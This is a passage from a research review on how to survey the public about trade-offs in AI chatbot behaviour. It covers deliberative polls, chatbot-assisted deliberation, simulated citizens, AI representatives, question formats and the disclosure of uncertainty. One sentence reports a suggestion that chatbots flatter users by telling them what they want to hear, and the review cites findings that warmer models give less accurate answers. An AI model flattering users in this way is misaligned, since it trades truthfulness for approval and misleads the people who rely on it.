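The Stanford lab considers these opinions noteworthy because people kept them after hearing the counterarguments. That reasoning is fair when an opinion was strong to begin with, as in Brazil, where 78% approved of globally recognised sources before the forum and 77% afterwards. But an average can also stay the same when equal numbers of people switch sides, and the samples were too small to detect most changes of less than half a point.

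### Changing a view and forming one

Both surveys used the same wording, so a changed question cannot explain these changes, as it could in the slider studies. Some of the changes seem to come from people forming a view for the first time. Among German participants, agreement that chatbots for information should be predictable rose from 63% to 75%, while "do not know" answers fell from 14% to 3% and disagreement hardly moved. Few Brazilian participants had been undecided about the undisclosed use of past conversations. Support for it fell from 42% to 30% and opposition rose from 43% to 57%, so a fair number of people must have changed sides.

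It is less clear that they did so because they had learned about costs. The briefing answered all five of the survey's factual questions. One asked what it means for a chatbot to hallucinate, or state falsehoods as though they were true. The share who answered correctly rose from 34% to 50% in the US, from 40% to 60% in Germany, and from 25% to 33% in Brazil. After a weekend on the subject, half of the Americans still did not know what the term meant, so they could read that a chatbot hallucinates and still be unable to weigh that against a friendly manner.

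Some participants also tried the technology between the two surveys. The share of American participants who had used ChatGPT or something similar rose from 60% to 71%, and the other countries had similar increases. Someone who first used a chatbot that week may have changed their mind about human-like conversation because of that experience rather than the briefing.

### From chatbots to agents

Later polls covered AI agents, which carry out tasks for users instead of only answering questions. In October 2024, nearly 900 people in India, Nigeria, Saudi Arabia, South Africa and Turkey considered trade-offs involving consent, transparency and human-like behaviour, according to Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis* (2025). Another 1,033 people served as controls.

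*Meta and Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab Release Results from Second Community Forum* reports that participants wanted agents that remember earlier conversations, especially if users can see and control what the agent keeps. They preferred agents adapted to their culture over standardised ones, and they favoured human-like agents that respond to emotion. They seem more enthusiastic about human-likeness than the German and American participants in 2023, but the comparison is loose because different people answered different questions a year later.

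In October 2025, the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab ran a poll on regulation, described in *A National Deliberation on AI Policies*. In the poll, 202 people from across the US and 52 from Colorado discussed proposals in Colorado's law on AI systems that make predictions about people, for example in hiring, healthcare and housing. The control groups had 273 and 67 people, respectively. With only 52 participants, a result of 50% in the Colorado group has a margin of error of about 14 points, so only a very large change there would mean much. Two months later, the lab helped host a symposium in Washington on public attitudes to AI. The Hoover Institution lists two members of Congress among the fifty people who attended.

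Cohere, DoorDash, Meta, Microsoft, Oracle and PayPal took part in the Industry-Wide Forum of November 2025. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *People Shaping AI* reports that 503 people in the US and India discussed what AI agents should be allowed to do. They favoured agents for low-risk tasks and were cautious about medical and financial ones. But they were open to riskier uses if the agent had safeguards for privacy or user control, such as asking for approval before completing an action.

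People could show this openness and still be as worried about agents as before. A man may refuse to let an agent spend his money but agree to let it fill a basket that he checks before paying. He has the same attitude to risk in both cases, but the second agent is a different product. Safeguards also have drawbacks. An agent that keeps stopping for approval saves less time, and some users will approve everything without reading it. CIP, which joined the project, had asked in *Frontier AI Agents with collective input* how to trade off convenience, privacy, speed, efficacy and oversight. The lab has announced which safeguards people want, but not how much speed or convenience they would give up for them.

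A safeguard can also depend on an unsolved problem. A participant might accept an agent on condition that it always asks first, but developers cannot guarantee that a model follows its specification, so they may be unable to meet that condition through training alone.

Meta held a separate forum that month on AI wearables such as smart glasses, where people considered the trade-offs of sharing their data, according to the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab (2026). The lab also announced a second Industry-Wide Forum for 2026, with more companies and a wider range of topics. It does not seem to have published results by early December.

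### Separating information from discussion

None of these forums can separate the effect of the briefing on people's views from that of the discussion, because participants had both and the controls had neither. A 2017 South Korean poll on whether to resume or halt construction of two nuclear reactors, Shin-Kori 5 and 6, did survey people between the briefing and the discussion. *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* (Jang, Min and colleagues, 2026) gives the results by stage, leaving out people who were undecided.

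| Stage | Share in favour of resuming |
|---|---|
| Before any information | 57.0% |
| After presentations and study materials | 59.3% |
| After a three-day session of discussion | 59.2% |

The balance of opinion changed slightly when participants received the information, and it did not change further over three days of discussion. The discussion may still have changed individual views. The figures leave out the undecided, so they would be the same if hundreds of people made up their minds during the session and split 59 to 41. People could also have switched sides in both directions in roughly equal numbers. The session included more expert presentations and time for questions, so the figures don't isolate the effect of discussion.

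An experiment from October 2026, reported in *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection* (Li, Qian and colleagues, 2026), followed individuals instead. The 1,173 American participants each read a neutral primer on one of three policies: police use of live facial recognition, work requirements for Medicaid (public health insurance for people on low incomes), or an end to federal funding for public broadcasting. Everyone rated the policy on a seven-point scale. For the next seven minutes, one group watched an unrelated video, another wrote down their thoughts in answer to set questions, and a third talked to a chatbot that asked about their reasons and assumptions without taking a side. Everyone then discussed the policy by text in groups of three.

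By the end, people had moved by an average of 0.79 points after the video, 0.76 after writing and 0.73 after the chatbot, and the differences were well within chance. The groups differed only in when they moved. The chatbot group had already moved by 0.42 points before the discussion, compared with 0.24 in the video group, and then moved less during it (0.55 points against 0.70). Thinking a question through in private seems to produce some of the movement that would otherwise happen during discussion. Li and colleagues cite earlier research on citizens' juries by Robert Goodin and Simon Niemeyer, who found that jurors shifted more while gathering information and reflecting than while formally deliberating.

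The video group's answers shifted by 0.24 points although its members had learned nothing about the policy in the meantime, so they were probably just answering a little differently the second time. Some of the movement in every group must have the same cause, and nobody can tell how much without a group that skipped the discussion.

Preparing with the chatbot improved the conversation. A language model scored the transcripts for qualities such as justification and respect, and about 62% of the chatbot groups scored above the median video group. The benefit came from groups whose members disagreed. Chatbot preparation could therefore help an organiser get better reasons from people, even if discussion hardly changes the final percentages.

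The experiment does not measure how disclosing trade-offs affects people's ratings. People gave their first rating after reading the primer, so that rating already included any effect of the facts themselves. A poll on AI values could measure this effect by briefing a random third of its sample and sending them straight to the second survey.

### Talking to a chatbot instead

Discussion with a chatbot is much cheaper than a weekend of discussion with hundreds of other people. In *DeliberationBench*, Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx (2026) tested whether the two move opinion in the same direction. They took 65 proposals from four earlier deliberative polls, including Meta's 2023 forum, and assigned each of 4,088 Americans to one of six language models. Three-quarters discussed the proposals with the model, and the rest talked to it about travel.

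Proposals that gained support in the deliberative polls also tended to gain it after these conversations, which lasted about ten minutes. This pattern held for questions about both chatbots and American politics, but not among people who had talked about travel. It was similar whichever model people used.

This suggests that much of the net change in a deliberative poll comes from the arguments, which people can encounter without joining a group. The evidence is not strong, because the American changes in Meta's forum were mostly small, and two sets of small changes can be correlated without matching on any particular proposal. Individual answers moved more on the chatbot questions (1.30 points out of ten) than on the political ones (0.94), perhaps because people's views about chatbots were less settled.

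The chatbot conversations, however, left the average gap between Democrats and Republicans practically unchanged, while the deliberative polls narrowed it by 0.31 points. Hewitt and colleagues suggest that chatbots may be more likely than a stranger with opposing views to tell people what they want to hear, but they did not test this. It is also awkward to ask a company's chatbot to help someone decide how that company's chatbots should behave.

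### Simulated citizens and AI representatives

Some researchers have gone further and tried replacing the participants with language models. Jang and colleagues gave models the profiles of Korean citizens and asked them policy questions from national surveys. The simulated answers differed from those of real people by 23 to 31 percentage points, depending on the model. When two real groups differed, such as older and younger people, the main model they tested got the direction of the difference right in 49 of 110 comparisons and wrong in 51.

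They then recreated the nuclear poll, using the records of 498 real respondents. Before the simulated panels read anything, support for resuming construction ranged from 29% to 89%, depending on the model. After a debate, a majority of every simulated panel wanted to halt construction, whereas 59% of the real panel ended in favour of resuming it. The debates read well, and many of the simulated citizens changed sides. But they ended up with roughly the same views when they could not see what the others had written, so they were mostly not persuading one another. Jang and colleagues think that such simulations may be useful for finding arguments, which an organiser could use to check a briefing for gaps. At present, the simulations are no use for forecasting what people would think once they knew the costs.

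An AI representative speaks for a real person, so researchers don't have to invent one. In *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents*, Anthis, Burke and colleagues (2026) first let agents with simulated clients draft policies in open-ended discussions. The agents agreed as soon as the rules allowed, and the simulated clients were easily satisfied. The researchers therefore switched to a task in which each group had to divide a budget among four priorities, such as limits on government surveillance and personal ownership of data. Giving more to one priority then meant giving less to another, and disagreement appeared. The two tasks differ much as an importance rating differs from a trade-off question.

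In the main experiment, 746 people each tried three procedures: joining a discussion with four AI agents, sending an agent to speak for them after an interview, and giving an interview to a single AI system that wrote the budget alone. Their satisfaction averaged 7.6, 6.9 and 6.1 respectively on a ten-point scale. Their preferred budgets changed by 15.4 percentage points when they took part themselves and by 13.9 when an agent did so for them.

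The 1.5-point gap is statistically significant but small, and no group simply answered twice, so part of each change may be ordinary inconsistency. None of the procedures involved talking to other people, either. Compared with a real deliberative poll, a representative might therefore give its client even less chance to reconsider than these figures suggest.

Agents that represent people can also distort the result. In nearly 6,000 simulated discussions, an agent pulled the group's budget closer to its client's wishes when the client told it to write longer messages or be less cooperative. Of the five underlying models tested, Claude Opus 5 was the most influential and Mistral Large the least. A consultation run this way would give more weight to people who know how to instruct an agent.

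### Company sponsors and outside checks

AI companies have an interest in the results of these polls and help design them. Meta chose the four countries for its 2023 forum, and all four have many Meta users. Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents* lists that forum's guiding questions as how people should use agents and where users see the most value in them. The second question resembles one from a market research survey.

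The main safeguard is that outsiders check the briefings. The Industry-Wide Forum's briefings were reviewed by CIP, the Center for Democracy and Technology (a digital rights group) and academics from two Indian institutions, some of whom also answered participants' questions. CIP was not entirely independent, since it advised the companies on the project, according to Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Industry-Wide Deliberative Forum Invites Public to Weigh In*.

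The results of the 2023 forum do not look as if a company controlled the briefing. Some would have pleased a company, such as the share of participants who thought AI had a positive impact, which rose by 4 to 9 points in every country. The published comparison with the controls covers only the proposals, so some of this rise might have happened without the forum. Participants also became more aware of bias, however. In the US, the share who agreed that chatbots replicate biases in their training data rose by 12 points. The most consistent change of opinion was against using people's conversations without telling them, which a company that profits from personal data would not have tried to encourage.

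Vetting a briefing helps less with topics the organisers leave off the agenda. Many of the 2023 proposals came in pairs, one letting chatbots use a feature secretly and the other with the user's knowledge. Participants nearly always preferred to know, and Chang and colleagues conclude that they valued transparency. No doubt they did, but users give up almost nothing by being told. The organisers included no proposal on whether people would accept more wrong answers from a human-like chatbot, or pay for one that collects no data. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher later found that warmer models are less accurate. Nobody had measured this in 2023, so the organisers could not have disclosed it then, but the organisers of a forum held now could.

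It is also hard to tell what sponsors do with the answers. After the 2024 forum, Meta promised to publish more about how it acts on the results and to support independent researchers analysing the data. The lab promised to call past participants and explain what had come of their work. The Living Library describes a technical paper by Malkin and Alnemr that examines who commissions deliberative projects driven by large technology companies and what the projects are allowed to decide.

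In *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, the political theorist Hélène Landemore (2026) proposes a citizens' assembly that represents humanity's diversity and is independent of AI companies and national governments. Such an assembly could ask questions that a sponsor would rather avoid. Experts would still have to decide what goes into the briefing, and Hewitt and colleagues point out that nobody can make that choice from a neutral position. AI companies might also find the assembly's conclusions easier to ignore than those of a forum they had paid for.

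## Question formats that build the cost into the answer

Researchers can build a cost into a question in several ways, and the same person may seem to hold different views depending on the format. Besides running choice experiments, researchers can ask people to set a slider, compare improvements, allocate points, rate consequences or put together a package. Some recent methods use a conversation instead.

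To compare these formats, imagine a respondent called Nadia and a company deciding how its chatbot should behave. The chatbot currently has a plain tone. Out of 100 questions, it answers 65 correctly, gets 10 wrong and declines 25. The company could make it warmer or more willing to answer, but either change would add wrong answers.

| Change | Wrong answers it adds, per 100 questions | Most that Nadia would accept |
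|---|---|---|
| Slightly warm tone | 1 | 2 |
| Warm tone | 4 | 3 |
| Very warm tone | 7 | 4 |
| Attempt 10 of the declined questions | 2 | 3 |
| Attempt another 10 | 5 | 3 |

These numbers are invented, although 7 is close to the average increase that Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher measured. Nadia could not list the numbers in the last column if asked. If a question format could recover all of them, the company would know to give her a slightly warm chatbot that attempts ten more questions and gets 13 wrong.

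### The two-ended slider

Nadia sees a line with four marked points: "plain, 10 wrong answers", "slightly warm, 11", "warm, 14" and "very warm, 17". She sets the marker on "slightly warm". The researcher learns that she would accept one more wrong answer to go from plain to slightly warm, but not another three to go from slightly warm to warm.

One movement reveals this much only because the stops are numbered. The slider that Nussberger and colleagues used had no numbers. Their participants had to pass comprehension checks, and some of them saw the two ends swapped. These were sensible precautions, but they could not define what an unmarked position meant.

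A slider also handles only one conflict at a time, so this one reveals nothing about declined questions. It also can't record a condition. *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (2025) reports the same problem with its own controls, which let people choose the values they want their feed to favour. A user could not ask for posts that express caring and societal security only when the subject is politics. Nadia might likewise want a very warm chatbot when she is upset and a plain one the rest of the time. If she put the marker in the middle, the researcher would wrongly conclude that she wants a moderately warm chatbot all the time.

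### Swing weighting

Swing weighting avoids the problem of weights without ranges by having people compare specific improvements. Nadia first imagines the worst chatbot on offer, which has a plain tone, gets 20 questions wrong and declines 25. The best levels on offer are a very warm tone, 10 wrong answers and 5 declined questions. The researcher asks which quality she would move to its best level first if she could move only one.

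A respondent chooses to reduce wrong answers first, so that improvement scores 100. She would reduce declined questions next and considers that improvement 60% as valuable, so it scores 60. Warmth scores 40. Dividing each score by the total of 200 gives weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. Since 100 points represent 10 fewer wrong answers, the 40 points for warmth represent 4 fewer. The researcher can predict that she would accept up to 4 more wrong answers in exchange for a very warm tone, but would refuse 7.

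If wrong answers could fall only from 20 to 15, that improvement would be worth half as much to her. She would then rank declined questions first with a score of 100, followed by wrong answers at 83 and warmth at 67. Her weights should change in this way when the range does, and Fischer's job experiment suggests that comparing improvements helps people adjust them.

The method measures only the move from worst to best, and analysts often estimate the values in between with a straight line. If the steps in warmth are equal, a slightly warm tone is a third of the way up, so its estimated value would be 1.3 wrong answers instead of the respondent's actual 2. A company that could provide that tone with 1.5 extra wrong answers would wrongly conclude that she didn't want it. Asking about the steps in between would fix this, but it would make a demanding task longer. The method also works badly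 for people who refuse to trade, because a score of zero for warmth could mean either indifference or a refusal to accept any extra wrong answers.

### A fixed budget of points

Nadia now divides 100 points among accuracy, willingness to answer and warmth, giving them 50, 30 and 20. These match her swing weights, but they mean the same thing only if she had the same ranges in mind. A survey that just lists the three qualities leaves her to imagine the ranges. The fixed total stops her from calling everything very important, but the question doesn't tie her 20 points for warmth to any amount of warmth or any number of wrong answers.

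*How to build a campfire?* (2026) describes a consultation on new ways of heating homes that used both a points budget and choices with consequences. People divided 45 points among nine statements about values such as saving money, equality and individual freedom of choice, then set three sliders to show which policies they wanted. Those who had given the most points to low costs still generally chose individual solutions, which cost more. They may have wanted to decide for themselves even more than they wanted low bills, or thought the extra cost was small. A planner who had seen only their points would probably have expected them to choose cheaper solutions.

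Researchers can also rank values by making people choose between them two at a time. For *The Constitutional Coverage Trilemma in AI Governance* (2026), 1,649 American adults chose between every pairing of five values, including safety, helpfulness and honesty. Each pair appeared twice, in opposite orders, and on average people made the same choice both times for 79% of pairs. They took about nine seconds longer over the pairs on which they switched. The paper interprets switching as indifference rather than carelessness, which seems reasonable. But this method only counts how often each value wins. Nadia would probably choose accuracy over warmth both times, and the company would not learn that she would accept one more wrong answer for a slightly warm tone.

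### Rating the consequences before choosing

In the information and choice questionnaire, people read the likely consequences of each option and rate them before they choose. Peter Neijens and colleagues developed it for a Dutch national debate on nuclear power. *An instrument for collecting informed opinions* (Neijens, de Ridder and Saris, 1992) explains that respondents had to choose three of six ways to provide electricity, such as natural gas, wind or nuclear power. Each option had a card listing six to nine consequences. A committee that included people from different sides of the debate approved the wording. Where experts disagreed, the card gave their different opinions and explained the dispute on the back.

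Respondents marked each consequence as unimportant, an advantage or a disadvantage, and gave a number for its size. They added up the advantages and disadvantages of each option and then chose one, but they didn't have to follow their totals.

For the chatbot, Nadia might receive three cards and rate each consequence from −9 to +9, the scale used in a later version of the questionnaire.

| Consequence | Warm version | Cautious version | Forthcoming version |
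|---|---|---|---|
| Tone | Very warm: +4 | Plain: 0 | Plain: 0 |
| Wrong answers | 17: −9 | 10: −2 | 17: −9 |
| Declined questions | 25: −7 | 25: −7 | 5: −1 |
| Total | −12 | −9 | −10 |

She chooses the cautious version, and her ratings show the forthcoming one came close. But no card offered a slightly warm version that attempts ten more questions, which she would have rated −7. With this format, respondents can only pick the best of the options the organisers thought of.

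The first questionnaire went to 1,574 people. An interviewer took each person through an example and left the booklet for a week. About 81% completed every task, with slightly lower rates among older and less educated people. Of those who finished, 68% chose the three options that their own ratings favoured. There were 20 possible combinations, so guessing would have produced a match about 5% of the time.

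Ratings and choices may also have matched because people adjusted their ratings to suit a choice they had already made. *Providing Information in Public Opinion Surveys* (van Knippenberg and Daamen, 1996) cites a comparison that is evidence against this. Ratings and choices matched less well among people who chose first and rated the consequences afterwards.

Van Knippenberg and Daamen tested a later version with 991 people, who chose two energy options from ten permitted combinations. Respondents first practised on a fictitious problem, and a computer added up their ratings. About half chose the combination to which their ratings gave the highest total, from 46% of the least educated group to 55% of the most educated.

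Two months later, 202 of them chose again without the cards. The least educated group changed an average of 1.13 of their two options, compared with 0.51 in the most educated group. Informed answers may therefore not last, particularly among people who find the format hardest. Some of the changes may have happened because people had forgotten what the cards said.

*A critical test of the choice questionnaire for collecting informed public opinions* (1997) reports an experiment in which people given different information made significantly different choices, so they evidently used what they read.

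### Choosing a package within a limit

In participatory value evaluation, people advise a decision-maker who has limited resources. Nadia sees the five possible changes to the chatbot and may choose any combination that adds no more than ten wrong answers. She picks the slightly warm tone and the first ten extra questions. Together they add three wrong answers, seven fewer than the limit allows.

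Unlike the three cards, this shows the company which package she really wants. The unused errors also show that she stopped by choice, not because she had reached the limit. The researcher would estimate exchange rates by showing other people different figures, such as four extra errors for the same ten questions.

*Public participation in crisis policymaking* (Mouter, Hernandez and Itten, 2021) describes how almost 30,000 Dutch people used the method in spring 2020 to advise on relaxing the COVID-19 lockdown. They considered eight options, such as reopening restaurants or letting care homes admit visitors, and saw how each might affect deaths, lasting injuries, household incomes and pressure on the health service. They could not choose a package that raised pressure on the health service by more than 50%, and they could recommend no relaxation. On average, a representative panel accepted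 a 28% increase in that pressure and volunteers accepted 32%. The researchers delivered the results less than a month after they began designing the exercise.

About 80% of participants called it a good method, and about a third said taking part had changed their opinion. Some found it too complex. Others became suspicious because different people saw different figures, which the researchers had to vary to estimate exchange rates.

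According to Mouter and colleagues, participants considered preventing 100 deaths among people under 70 as good as preventing 168 among people over 70. If the errors in the two underlying estimates are independent, the data would fit any number from about 90 to 250 in place of 168.

The death figures also seem to have had little influence on people's choices. The most popular option was to reopen "contact professions", which include osteopaths and tattooists, and one of the least popular was to lift all restrictions in the northern provinces. Taken literally, the model's coefficients imply that the gap in appeal between these two options was as large as the effect of 30,000 extra deaths among people over 70. Yet participants saw figures of only 200 to 1,000 such deaths for the contact professions, so they were clearly judging the options mostly on other grounds. In a sample of 600 people's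 comments, 113 objected that freeing only the north would undermine solidarity.

Participants in a chatbot study might also choose a warm tone because they like warmth, and ignore the number of errors shown beside it. This format varies that number, so the researcher could at least detect whether participants were ignoring it.

### Asking about conflicts between choices and reasons

Suppose Nadia chooses the cautious chatbot but writes, "I hate being brushed off when I'm upset." She has put accuracy first, but the reason she gives is about warmth. A system that detected the mismatch could ask her about it, and she could explain that she wants warmth only in some situations.

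Liscio, Siebert and colleagues (2024) propose a system of this kind in *Value Preferences Estimation and Disambiguation in Hybrid Participatory Systems*. They tested parts of it on data from a Dutch town's energy consultation, in which 1,376 people divided 100 points among six policies and 876 explained at least one of their choices. The researchers estimated each person's priorities from the points, from the values mentioned in the explanations, and from both together. When the two sources conflicted, the combined method gave priority to the explanation. Its estimates agreed with those of human judges 2.64 times as often as estimates from points alone.

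That comparison makes the combined method look better than it is. The points-only method counted every policy as serving cost-effectiveness, so that value always ranked first. Explanations alone did about as well as the combination. The judges were also a weak standard, since they agreed on only 45% of the 269 comparisons they both made.

The researchers simulated replies to the follow-up questions, using labels that annotators had already given to the explanations, rather than asking real participants. In the simulation, asking the people with the largest mismatches improved the estimates no more than asking people at random.

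### Guided reflection and editable statements

In a reflective dialogue like those Blair and colleagues tested, a chatbot might ask Nadia whether warmth still mattered when she only wanted a fact. A language model then uses the transcript as a description of what she wants to judge new replies.

In the apple-picking study, reflection raised accuracy from 59% to 68%. In a second study, nine people decided what a self-driving car should do when someone was bound to be harmed, and accuracy rose from 53% to 65%. The dialogues averaged 16 minutes in the first study and 18 in the second.

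Simple labelling did better in the car study. A small neural network trained on 30 of a person's decisions predicted that person's other decisions with 79% accuracy. At the speed participants worked, 30 decisions would have taken about seven minutes. The dialogue also influenced what people said they wanted. Several participants in the apple study changed their definition of respect after the chatbot suggested features to consider. They may have thought harder about it or simply adopted the chatbot's suggestions.

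In *From Weights to Words*, Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas (2026) let people directly correct a model's conclusions about their preferences. Participants made 20 choices between films or between responses to moral dilemmas. After each choice, some of them saw three short statements of what that choice suggested about their preferences. One group could keep or remove each statement. Another could change its strength, on a scale from "skip" to "love" in the film study. About 450 people took part in each study, and a typical session lasted 10 minutes for films and 14 for dilemmas.

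| How people could edit | Change in accuracy, moral dilemmas (percentage points) | Change in accuracy, films (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Keep or remove | +4.5 | −0.7 (not significant) |
| Change the strength | +2.3 | +2.6 |

In all four cases, people preferred the summary of their tastes that used their edits. This was true even of the people who kept or removed statements about films, whose edits did not improve the predictions. A person's approval of a statement about her preferences is therefore weak evidence that it will predict her choices.

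The method may also work less well for chatbots. Wojtowicz and colleagues applied it to chatbot responses without testing it on people. The 15 features it found, such as conciseness and emotional resonance, captured about 6% of the variation between responses, whereas ten features captured about 15% for films and for dilemmas.

None of these three methods gave participants a measured cost for each value. "You like warm replies" would be true of Nadia but would not help the company choose between versions. An editable statement could include the cost, such as "You would accept up to seven more wrong answers per 100 for a very warm tone," and Nadia could change the seven to a four.

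### From an answer to a rule

| Format | Effort | Main difficulty | Room to refuse the exchange | What a developer could use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slider | One movement | Knowing what the middle means | Only by choosing an end | A default level of warmth |
| Swing weighting | A few hard comparisons | Imagining the worst version | Poor, since zero looks like indifference | A limit on extra errors |
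| Points | One division | Knowing what a point buys | Poor, for the same reason | A rough order of priority |
| Information and choice questionnaire | Dozens of ratings | Keeping many consequences in mind | Little, since people must choose | A preferred version, with reasons |
| Participatory value evaluation | One online session | Combining several effects | Good, since people can choose nothing | A package of behaviours |
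| Conversation | About 10 to 18 minutes | Spotting a wrong summary | Good, if the system records refusals | An instruction with conditions |

In the lockdown exercise, people could also refuse by naming options that the government should not consider at all. Another form of refusal is not using the system. In the workshops for *Co-Constructing Alignment*, 12 researchers who use language models in their work imagined new ways to influence the models. They proposed controls such as sliders and maps, but also treated deliberately not engaging with a model as a legitimate response. Most surveys about chatbots have no way to record that answer.

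The results that are easiest to calculate with are harder to write into a model specification, which describes behaviour in sentences. A chatbot cannot apply "Accept up to four more wrong answers in 100 for a very warm tone" in the middle of a conversation, because it cannot count its own mistakes, but the company could use that limit when deciding which version to release. Nadia's package, "Be slightly warm, and attempt a question when you are fairly sure of the answer", is closer to a rule the chatbot could follow.

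Nadia might say in a conversation, "Be very warm with people who are upset, and plain otherwise," and the company could put that in the document almost unchanged. But Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher measured an accuracy gap of 11.9 points for users who expressed sadness, about three times the most Nadia would accept for a very warm tone. The company should show her that figure before adopting her rule.

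Combining many people's rules is harder still. In Blair and colleagues' apple study, a single network trained on everyone's judgments of respect was right 48% of the time, no better than guessing. In the car study, where people agreed more, a shared network was right 77% of the time. A developer can write one rule for everyone more easily when people mean roughly the same thing by a value. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale consider the disagreement over guardrails moral rather than empirical. A better question format could measure how many people are on each side and what they would give up, but the developer would still have to decide which side's rule to adopt.

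## Writing a briefing that states costs and unsolved problems fairly

Participants need a briefing on the downsides of each option and on what nobody can yet deliver, whatever format the question uses. The writer may worry that admitting ignorance will make people distrust the rest. Researchers have tested this worry mostly with statistics and health advice, and only recently with AI.

### How people react to admitted uncertainty

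van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues (2020), in *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers*, ran four online experiments with 4,249 people. In the first, participants read a short text about unemployment in the UK, tigers in India or global warming. Some saw only an estimate, such as 1,484,000 unemployed people. Others also saw a range (1,413,000 to 1,555,000), or a sentence saying that the figure was uncertain and "could be somewhat higher or lower". Trust in the figure averaged 4.52 out of 7 for the bare estimate, 4.31 with the range and 3.51 with the sentence.

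Across the four experiments, a range reduced trust in the figure by 0.15 standard deviations, and the sentence by 0.55. The range had almost no effect on trust in the people who produced the figure. This held even for migration statistics, and people reacted alike whether they disliked or welcomed immigration. Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues found much the same in *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust* (2023), which tested COVID-19 figures with 10,519 people in 12 countries.

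So a briefing can give a range without losing much credibility, but people may not use the range well. When van der Bles and colleagues halved or doubled the width of a range, readers judged the figure about equally uncertain. Participants might treat "5 to 9 more wrong answers" much like "1 to 13 more", although someone who would accept at most 4 should react very differently to the two. A writer can help by saying which options look better at each end of the range.

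Averages also hide negative reactions. According to *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science*, 25–49% of participants in studies of environmental risk saw ranges as a sign of honesty and competence, but 8–20% saw them as a sign of dishonesty and incompetence.

An unsolved problem may have no numerical range to report. Gretton and Mastroianni (2025), in *Uncertainty communication, trust and health promotion*, distinguish a known gap in knowledge from disagreement between experts and from numerical uncertainty. All three occur in AI. Nobody can guarantee that a model will follow its specification, which is a known gap. Researchers disagree about whether explanations reduce accuracy. The rise in errors from training a model to be warm has been measured, with a margin of error.

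Disclosing numerical uncertainty usually does little harm to trust, but people tend to react badly to disagreement. The evidence on admitting known gaps is mixed. In one study that Gretton and Mastroianni review, college students found a cancer researcher more trustworthy when the researcher admitted the limits of a study. In a version run in shopping malls, the admission improved readers' opinion of the journalist but not of the researcher.

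Lower trust is also sometimes the right reaction. People who thought a figure was exact should trust it less once they see a range. *Negative consequences of failing to communicate uncertainties during a pandemic* warns, based on an experiment with vaccine announcements, that false certainty can do more damage later. When the vaccine turned out to be less effective than stated, participants who had read an uncertain announcement lost less trust in a government representative than those who had read a certain one. A company that consults people more than once has the same reason to be candid the first time.

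### Labels and warnings on AI systems

*Key Information Influencing Patient Decision-Making About AI in Health Care* (Zhu, 2026) tested labels for an imaginary smartwatch that detects an irregular heartbeat. In one experiment, 340 American patients compared 16 pairs of labels and chose which device they would trust more and which they would rather use.

| What the label said | Effect on being trusted (percentage points) | Effect on being accepted |
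|---|---|---|
| A regulator has approved it | +19.3 | +13.3 |
| High rather than low accuracy | +16.6 | +14.9 |
| A doctor checks the results | +15.5 | +17.9 |
| It improves on usual care | +14.1 | +15.6 |
| Data sharing is opt-in, not opt-out | +9.0 | +10.9 |
| Experts endorse it | +7.3 | +9.0 |
| Outside rather than internal validation | +2.8 | +3.6 |
| The maker looks for faults before users report them | +0.1 | +0.7 |

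The items in the last two rows most resemble the limits that a briefing on AI values would have to disclose, and they hardly affected people's choices. Zhu suggests that the terms were too abstract, or that phrases such as "device will be audited" reassured people whichever version they read. Patients may well care about undetected faults but not have recognised them in that wording. The labels also never disclosed a known defect that nobody could fix, so the experiment cannot show how patients would react to one.

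In a second experiment, the same patients rated labels one at a time. They called the labels easy to understand in 84% of ratings, but Zhu did not test their comprehension. In 27% of ratings, they agreed that reading the label was too mentally demanding, although 78% of the sample had a university degree.

In *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (Zhou, Tu and colleagues, 2026), 500 Americans considered using chatbots for health information. About a quarter saw only the usual one-line disclaimer. The rest read a series of cards, each with a risk, a sample conversation and an explanation of what was wrong with it. Average trust was 3.13 out of 5 with the disclaimer and 2.73 with the cards. Cards about health risks reduced trust more than cards about general risks, but explaining how a language model produces such errors made no clear difference.

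The cards did not make people more confident about when to rely on a chatbot. Many wrote that they would check important information, but few said what they would check or how. The cards made people less inclined to prefer a chatbot to a search engine for medical questions, but people preferred the chatbot for emotional companionship whatever they had read. If that is typical, disclosing a warm assistant's errors may have little effect on the preferences of people who want it for company.

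Part of the drop in trust may have come from the procedure. The comparison group skipped the cards, so they did not spend several minutes thinking about risks or have the chance to guess what the researchers expected of them.

Disclosing a limit had less effect in *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* (Ventura, Katzke and colleagues, 2026), in which 418 people in the UK judged 15 predictions by an AI system that looks for skin cancer. One group first learned that rotating, blurring or brightening a photo could greatly change the prediction, even though the mole was the same. A check showed that the group had taken in this message, but its effects on trust were small and inconsistent.

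Ventura and colleagues conclude that the cases people saw affected their trust more than what they had read beforehand, but the evidence for this is weaker than it looks. In the raw ratings, the set of cases explained 6.4% of the variation in trust and the information people read explained another 5.4%. The difference is large, about 31% versus 3%, only when the researchers measure how far each person's trust was from the system's actual performance. Performance differed between the sets, so that distance would have varied even if everyone had given identical ratings.

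These experiments provide very little evidence about value preferences. They measured whether people trusted a system, understood a label or would use a device, but not which qualities people thought an AI system should put first. The results can help someone write a clear briefing, but they are not a basis for predicting what people will want after reading it.

### Why an unsolved problem needs different wording

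Respondents can accept a cost in exchange for a benefit, but they cannot resolve an unsolved problem that way. For example, a respondent who wants an assistant that never agrees with a false belief cannot get that guarantee by accepting a colder tone.

A respondent can give a conditional answer, so the survey can include one question about what the company should do if nobody can fix the problem and another about what it should do if somebody can. She might choose a plain assistant in the first case and a warm one in the second. The company can act on the first answer now and treat the second as a reason to work on the problem.

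She also needs the option to wait. Waiting makes little sense when the cost is known and permanent, since she would face the same choice next year. It can make sense when researchers are testing a remedy, or when the harm would be hard to undo. But waiting has consequences too, so the briefing should state what would happen in the meantime, including whether a vote to wait would keep the company's present assistant in use.

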